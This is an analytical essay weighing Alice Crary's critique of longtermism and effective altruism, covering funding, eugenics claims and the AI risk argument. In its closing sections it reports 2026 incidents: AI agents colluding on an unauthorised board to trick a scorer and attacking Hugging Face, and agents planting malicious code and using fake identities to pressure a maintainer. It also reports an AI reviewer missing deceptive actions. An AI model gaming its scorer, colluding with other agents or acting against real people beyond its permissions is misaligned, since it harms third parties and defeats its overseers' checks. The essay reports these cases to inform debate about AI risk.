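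The appeal shows that longtermist reasoning about charity is older than EA, but it is less clear whether that reasoning produced EA. Crary notes that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 blog post, but the post is about people's tendency to pay roughly the same to save two thousand birds as two hundred thousand, and has nothing to do with AI. She also writes that Ord, who was active on Yudkowsky's site by 2009, "would have been aware" of the connection, which is a guess about what he had read. EA can also be traced to Singer's 1972 essay on famine, independently of California's AI circles. Crary's more careful claim that EA "stemmed partly" from discussions about AGI fits this evidence better than the line about the parent and the child.

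Calling EA a Trojan horse requires still more evidence, because the metaphor implies concealment. Gleiberman herself quotes MacAskill and another leader, Ben Todd, complaining in public that people wrongly think EA is only about poverty, which would be odd if poverty were the disguise. She also chose not to interview members because she expected their answers to be less candid than what she could find on the forums. Forum posts show how leaders hoped newcomers would develop, but they are weaker evidence that the leaders did not care about poverty.

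In 2023 Crary used longtermism as her example of where detached moral reasoning leads when people apply it to the future. If transhumanism came first, then Bostrom already wanted the posthuman future and later used utilitarian arithmetic to justify it. That would fit the claim that longtermism is an ideology, but it would make longtermism a worse example of where impartial reasoning leads.

### Who paid whom?

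Crary's main example of funding is the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. Gleiberman provides figures for Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $14 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | $650 million (2021) |
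| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million (2017) |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million to launch it |
| Open Philanthropy | Irina Conboy's research on ageing | $8.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Ed Boyden's brain-mapping group at MIT | $3 million (2016) |

Crary says that "AI billionaires fund" the institutes. But Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and by her own figures he gave the Future of Life Institute about 46 times as much as Musk did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fits her description better. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and was a major donor to Bostrom's institute, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. Gleiberman writes that Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and FTX put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that effective altruists lead or staff,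 including the AI company Anthropic.

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, a charitable funder gave money to an AI developer in the name of safety, and ChatGPT then set off a race to build larger models. Gleiberman thinks such grants sped up the harms they were supposed to prevent. This is more embarrassing for effective altruists than anything in Crary's account of the donors, because it means they helped to build what they feared. How much they helped is uncertain, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years after the grant, and the company might well have managed without the charitable money.

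Gleiberman's other example is weaker. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who shared a $1,145,000 AI safety grant in 2018, also co-founded Covariant, whose robots replace warehouse workers. She doesn't show that the grant contributed to the robots.

### Building AGI as philanthropy

In the Oxford Union debate *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary (2026) compared AI companies with petrol companies that advertise their work for polar bears. She mentions the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations as earlier examples of this kind of philanthropy. Carnegie had to give his money away, but on the longtermist view Crary describes, an AI company can count its own product as the gift without donating anything.

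Crary quotes Musk on his businesses: "They are philanthropy." This is thin evidence about AGI, since his businesses also make cars and rockets. OpenAI is a clearer case. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Altman kept the slogan when he later started a for-profit division. Open Philanthropy treated OpenAI as a charity by giving it a grant.

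Crary says that longtermist philosophers defend this view of AGI on moral grounds, but the praise she quotes comes from company leaders. Ord and MacAskill ask people to prevent an AI catastrophe, which is different from asking anyone to build AGI. Gleiberman supplies the missing argument for building it, quoting Bostrom as saying "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed", and Nate Soares, who led Yudkowsky's institute, as calling a future without AGI a tragedy on the scale of extinction. Anyone who accepts this, and also expects somebody to build AGI soon, has a reason to want the most careful company to build it first, and that company can then present its haste as a public service.

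Crary says longtermism cannot excuse the exploited workers, the biased algorithms and the data centres' use of water and energy, because the moral theory behind it is wrong. A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on her theory of value, is that however many people may live in the future, a present harm can be excused for their sake only if it is necessary to bring that future about. An AI company could double its data labellers' pay and still build AGI. The excuse therefore fails by longtermists' own standards in many of the cases Crary cares about, although it is harder to dismiss for energy, which large models need.

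Crary's other complaint, which many critics share, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) reports the same worry about data theft and biased algorithms. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder criticism. It takes long-term risks from AI seriously, but objects to AGI as the sole focus and says that longtermism and EA receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. To support her stronger claim that extinction talk leaves present harms with less attention than they would otherwise get, Crary would need some measure of attention over time, and she doesn't offer one.

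In her Oxford Union remarks, Crary says that tech giants which "just yesterday" tied humanity's fate to safe machines are now backing away from their safety programmes, and that the AI industry is attracting more money than any investment wave in history. If investors keep funding companies that drop the longtermist language, the language was less important to the industry than the word "cover" suggests. Crary answers that it was a key part of how the industry got to this point, which is possible but hard to test. Bold predictions about AI are older than longtermism. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds them from the field's early days onward and attributes them to vague theory, the worldviews of the people involved and opportunism.

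### Eugenics and historical time

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres trace the same history further back. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI descends from twentieth-century British and American eugenics, and that the racism, ableism and class prejudice of eugenics survive among the people building AGI.

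Their evidence is mostly about intellectual ancestry. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996, a scandal that Crary thinks the public largely overlooked. This evidence reveals something about Bostrom and his associates, but it doesn't explain why AI systems produce biased results. A model that learns from prejudiced text can repeat the prejudice regardless of who built it or what they had read.

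Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can list the tests it would need. They would rather have researchers build systems for defined tasks. A reader can accept this argument without accepting that the ideology descends from eugenics.

In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (2024), Asher Kessler of the London School of Economics calls longtermism an important ideological source for the leaders of big technology companies. Kessler argues that it changes the balance between past, present and future in a way that differs from the modern idea of progress. Kessler's critique draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote in 1940 that the image of enslaved ancestors gives the oppressed more strength than the image of liberated grandchildren.

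Benjamin's remark fits the arithmetic of longtermism fairly well. In a sum of expected wellbeing, the dead contribute nothing, since no action can now improve their lives. A claim to reparations for slavery would count only through its effects on people alive now or later. This point resembles Crary's view that some injustices are invisible to anyone who ignores their history, but it is easier to check because the sum plainly excludes the past. Longtermists don't have to rely on the sum alone. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people owe it to earlier generations to protect what they built. But this duty is based on what earlier generations achieved and leaves out the wrongs done to them, which were Benjamin's concern.

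Gleiberman blames a deliberate strategy, Gebru and Torres blame an inherited prejudice, and Kessler blames a way of thinking about time. Gleiberman's objection would lose much of its force if effective altruism's leaders turned out to be sincere about poverty. Kessler's would still apply even if nobody had ever funded longtermism.

### People who want AI to stop

The writer Ozy Brennan objects that the term TESCREAL lumps together people who disagree with one another. Crary's own lectures include examples of such disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" she cites, is wholly positive about AI, while Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and to destroy "rogue" data centres by airstrike, even at the risk of nuclear war. The acronym also covers people who only give to malaria charities.

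Crary says that doomers (her word for people who fear that AGI will kill everyone) and accelerationists, despite their disagreements, both regard AGI as humanity's most important enterprise. The two camps also have historical links. In 2006 Yudkowsky helped to start a conference on superhuman AI with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. But a label that covers both Andreessen and Yudkowsky is of little use for assigning blame, because it doesn't distinguish people who would fund a data centre from people who would try to close one.

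Longtermist writings do not support the race to AGI as readily as Crary suggests. In "Astronomical Waste" Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years in colonising the nearby galaxies, although he estimates that even a one-second delay would lose more than 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. His reasoning is that if the future could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses one per cent of it, and an extra percentage point of survival gains about the same. When Musk linked to this article in 2022 as "likely the most important paper ever written", he was recommending an argument for almost any delay that makes AI safer. The argument does not support a permanent ban, however, and this is Gleiberman's point. She thinks effective altruists treat AGI as inevitable and desirable, which leaves only a choice between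 a safe version and a dangerous one.

Gleiberman argues that warnings about AGI can help the industry by making AGI seem real and close. She compares them to the "missile gap", the false Cold War belief that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union, which drove the arms race it was supposed to be a response to. There is some evidence for her argument. Musk and Altman both praised *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AGI, and in 2015 they co-founded OpenAI to build AGI. In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year.

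A warning about AGI can serve the industry whatever its author wants, and critical theorists have always judged an ideology by its effects rather than its followers' intentions. By that standard, the warnings have to actually help the industry, and a halt would deprive AI companies of their main product. If Crary counts calls for a race and calls for a halt as equally useful to the industry, it is hard to imagine a position on AGI that she would not count as useful. She also says that doomers consider building AGI more important than justice or the environment, which isn't true of Yudkowsky. At the Oxford Union she said that some champions of AGI think it justifies mass suffering and death, but she named nobody. The nearest example in her other lectures is Yudkowsky, who would risk nuclear war to prevent AGI. Her thesis is much more convincing about people who say that AGI is inevitable and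 that they should be the ones to build it.

### Do origins count against a view?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Crary mostly avoids it. In her Public Seminar lecture, she concludes that "worldly appeal doesn't reliably indicate good ideas", which is true but leaves open whether these particular ideas are bad. She gave the lecture on taking up a named chair, the Walter Eberstadt Professorship, and judging the lecture by who endowed the chair would be the same fallacy.

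Crary's thesis therefore needs the separate moral argument. If longtermists were right that AGI matters more than its present harms, their theory would justify those harms, and calling it "ideological cover" would be unfair. The history can't explain why a bad argument became popular until someone has shown that the argument is bad. Crary's own attempt to show this depends on the disputed theory of value behind her earlier articles. The objection that most of the harms are unnecessary doesn't depend on that theory, but it only shows that longtermism can't excuse those harms and doesn't refute longtermism itself.

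Funding matters when readers have to take somebody's word. Anyone can examine the claim that future people count morally, but few can judge how likely an AI catastrophe is, so most rely on specialists. Suppose a hundred researchers are evenly split, and donors support forty of those who expect a catastrophe and ten of those who don't. Four out of five funded researchers will then be issuing warnings, even though all of them are honest and the field is divided. Readers should therefore give less weight to the number of researchers issuing warnings, but no less to their arguments. The same applies to reassuring research that AI companies fund. Crary wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, which would reduce both biases whether or not longtermism is true.

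## Does the critique answer the arguments about AI risk?

Crary has written much more about the people who warn of an AI catastrophe than about whether they are right. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she says Ord and MacAskill give no good reason to rank "a deviant robot takeover" above climate change. She suspects they rank AI higher because it looks like a hazard their own tools could fix.

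Crary's 2026 lecture in Public Seminar adds two doubts about the technology. First, language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to mean what they say because they are sensitive to how often expressions occur in their data, but they are weak in accuracy and causal reasoning. Second, even an accurate model could not set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement without agency, by which she means the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She sees no reason to expect language models to acquire this ability.

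She also objects to the field's vocabulary. "AI safety", as she uses the term, covers only the catastrophe that a hypothetical rogue AGI might cause. It leaves out AI ethics, which deals with bias, worker exploitation, energy use and similar harms.

### The argument premise by premise

The standard argument for AI risk starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act at least as well as people. Developers train such a system by rewarding good results rather than by writing out its goals, so it may learn to produce whatever earned the reward instead of what they had in mind. Correcting it later may be hard, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody changes the goal or switches the system off. A capable enough system with the wrong goal could therefore take control from people, or kill them.

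| Premise | Crary's response |
|---|---|
| AI systems will become capable enough to do enormous harm | Doubts it, because language models lack understanding and self-improvement needs agency |
| Their goals may differ from what people want | Mentions the "alignment problem" but gives no argument about it |
| People may be unable to correct or stop them | Gives no argument about it |

Even on capability, Crary mostly attacks the idea that AI would become powerful quickly through runaway self-improvement, but human engineers could also make it powerful through steady work. Her point about understanding is open to a reply that David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism, described to the podcaster Jacob Haimes in October 2025 and credits to David Chalmers. The reply is to people who dismiss worries about superhuman intelligence because nobody can define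 intelligence. If scores on any bundle of tests and reasoning abilities rose far beyond the human level, it would not be very reassuring to say that this isn't really intelligence. It would be no more reassuring to say, as Crary might, that it isn't really understanding.

Crary comes closest to addressing the premise about goals when she describes AI whose values differ from "ours" and puts that word in quotation marks. She is right that people disagree about values and that a few companies should not settle the matter for everyone. But the argument about AI risk concerns systems that do things nobody intended, not even their makers.

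Her complaint about climate change is partly fair. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. Both figures are his own rough judgements, so the hundredfold gap between them is a weak basis for ranking the risks. But he gives reasons for the higher figure, roughly the three premises above, and Crary's essay doesn't discuss them.

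### Counting only the living

People don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and at that rate it would take more than 130 years to kill as many.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch use the same percentage to make the opposite point. They object that longtermists multiply a 1 per cent chance by virtually infinite future generations, so that no present concern can compete. This is a good objection to the longtermist calculation, but it doesn't apply to the smaller one, because eighty million deaths is a finite number that other concerns can outweigh. Warming that was certain to kill 100 million people, for example, would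 matter more. So a person who counts only the living has reason to worry about AI, and may also agree with Crary that longtermists rank climate change too low.

Müller and Spielkamp also point out that such probabilities are experts' personal judgements, not frequencies like those of coin tosses. The expected number of deaths depends heavily on these judgements, falling to 80,000 if the chance is one in 100,000. But a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a guess that the chance is close to zero.

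Crary might reply that adding up expected deaths already means taking the detached standpoint she rejects. But the worry about AI doesn't depend on adding up deaths. On the same assumption, a farmer in Malawi who had no say in building AI faces a 1 per cent chance that somebody else's project will kill her. The farmer can object to that as an injustice without knowing how many other people face the same risk.

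### What AI agents did in 2026

Crary gave her lectures in March and April 2026. That July, AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, were involved in two serious incidents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with the larger one. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied agents that OpenAI was putting through hacking exercises. According to a summary by one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.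 Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

This is strong evidence for the premise about goals. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack, but the agents pursued the score and harmed an uninvolved company in the process. The circumstances did encourage cheating, since the agents had instructions to hack and some tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

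The evidence on whether people can correct AI systems is mixed. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, so people could still stop it. But by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators had too many transcripts to read without help, so they relied largely on a model that had played a small part in the incident. Readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong, an online forum, quote a footnote about one case in which the AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. According to Greenblatt's summary, agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

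The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test. Agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

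In October AISI published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had done this. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less.

### Does harm require reflection?

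Crary calls her account of agency "a plausible classic view". It is close to Kant's, and many philosophers accept something like it as an account of what makes people responsible for their actions. But it is much too strict as a condition for being dangerous, since a wolf is dangerous to sheep even though it doesn't ask whether it ought to want them.

To pursue a goal, a system needs a way to generate possible next steps, a way to judge which of them bring the goal closer, and the means to act. Repeating this many times can lead to plans that nobody foresaw. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the most hazardous agents this way, as programs that keep prompting a language model for what to try next, sometimes for days without a human checking, and never stop trying. Newport blames the companies that build such systems, and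 he can consider the systems hazardous without believing they have minds.

The hacking incident also makes Crary's criterion hard to apply. One agent noticed what another was doing, wrote "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it", and stayed out. That may count as stepping back from an impulse, in which case some language models can already do what Crary sees no reason to expect of them. If it is only an imitation, hundreds of agents attacked a company without having that ability. AISI's replays suggest that reflection is a safeguard when it works, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it could describe the attack as harmful.

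Self-improvement doesn't obviously need reflection either. Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping the variations that worked, and part of AI research can be done by trying changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. Anthropic's model Claude already has enough agency to lead some AI research. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

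The estimate is not evidence of an explosion, however. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 per cent as long, making research about 1.35 times faster. An explosion would require AI to do nearly all of the work, or to find much better ideas than people do. Crary could have raised this doubt without a theory of agency, and it would have been harder to answer.

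### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. All the groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

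This is the best evidence available on public opinion, and it counts against the simplest version of the claim. But even if people can worry about two problems at once, a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. The experiments also measured what ordinary people thought just after reading a few headlines. Crary is more concerned with companies, donors and legislators, who may respond differently to years of warnings.

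Haimes estimates that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024. Some $136 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, which gave just over twice as much to global health and wellbeing. Private investment in AI start-ups that year was about $150 billion, more than 800 times the safety total. Thorstad replies that effective altruists claim to care about where the next dollar does the most good, and that they have moved very large sums away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $136 million would save some 27,000 lives. Counting only people now alive, the AI grants would do as much good if they cut the chance of everyone dying by 3.4 in a million. Researchers can test malaria nets in trials, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Thorstad's complaint is that poor people's health programmes lose money, which is different from Crary's complaint. It is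 less clear that AI ethics would have received the money.

Müller and Spielkamp offer some evidence about policy. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the movement had access to lawmakers, but showing that it distracted them would require knowing what the Senate would otherwise have done about bias or labour.

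More recently, Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has blamed effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that the administration's critics call this a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that it is "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction from AI a corporate publicity stunt, because the fear is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic (openparliament.ca). He accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risk to promote their products.

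Thorstad supports Crary's complaint about the term "AI safety". He says that researchers concerned with extinction have taken it over, and he would extend it to military uses of AI and the theft of information by foreign governments. But Crary's description of the field as concerned only with a theoretical rogue AGI no longer fits what its researchers do. METR and AISI spent the summer of 2026 investigating what existing models had done to real organisations. Crary also says that people who fear AGI often try to block other regulation, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, as saying that issues such as racial justice are not "as existentially serious" as a takeover. Hinton's remark ranks the two problems but doesn't call for blocking other regulation.

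### Critics who take the risk seriously

A critic can share many of Crary's objections and still think AI dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacks total utilitarianism almost as fiercely as she does. He argues that if AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people, the theory would favour giving them nearly everything. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such beings get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. This is close to Crary's scenario of trillions of posthumans. But Hendrycks worries about the theory because he thinks AI systems could soon be able to cause human extinction, and because people who hold the theory work at AI companies.

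His essay also has weaknesses. Much of its evidence about individuals is about who lived with or married whom, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. Utilitarians also have good reason to fear a misaligned AI, which might not promote anybody's wellbeing, including its own. Hendrycks prefers a theory on which people care more about those closer to them. This theory is closer to Adams's ethics of care than to anything in Crary, and it is open to Pettigrew's objection that rich people's help would stay among the rich.

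*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Williams sees these ties as a reason to doubt that effective altruists will stop a dangerous technology. Crary uses similar ties to argue that longtermism gives the industry moral cover.

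Müller and Spielkamp object to the focus on AGI because treating it as inevitable turns a political choice into a fact that everyone must plan around. They also suggest that human rights violations can weaken democracy, that weak democracies cooperate badly, and that countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with existential threats. They admit that the claim that longtermists neglect such causal chains needs more research. Still, the possible link between human rights and survival gives people who care about extinction a reason to support the movements Crary defends. Crary would probably dislike that reason because it makes justice a means to survival.

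Thorstad's method differs most from Crary's. He distrusts what he calls "one shot objections" to longtermism, such as the claim that duties to repair present injustice override all duties to the future, because proving a single fatal flaw requires a very strong premise. He prefers to combine many modest objections that most people can accept. Crary's composite critique is a one-shot objection, and its strong premise is her theory of value. Thorstad has also criticized the argument that AI systems will seek power whatever their goals, an argument that supports the premise about correction. He therefore challenges a part of the case for AI risk that Crary doesn't address, and his readers don't have to accept her views about Murdoch first.

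### An excuse or a forecast?

Crary's best defence is that she is criticising a moral excuse and doesn't need a forecast. Nothing that METR or AISI found in 2026 counts against this defence. Her lecture presents the doubts about language models as "an additional critique", after the moral argument is complete, and concludes that there is "simply no excuse" for overlooking the harms of building ever larger models. The excuse fails if AGI isn't coming, because the promised benefits will never arrive, and Crary says it fails even if AGI is coming, because projected future wellbeing cannot justify neglecting people now.

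The arguments about AI risk even strengthen Crary's criticism of exploitation. A company that believes its product might kill everyone has less excuse for exploiting data labellers than a company that makes a harmless product, such as shoes, has for exploiting its workers.

However, the defence covers only what Crary says about the excuse. She also calls rogue AGI "theoretical" and belief in its imminence "more religious than scientific", which are claims about what AI will do. A reader who agrees that AI companies have no excuse still needs to know whether their systems will be safe.
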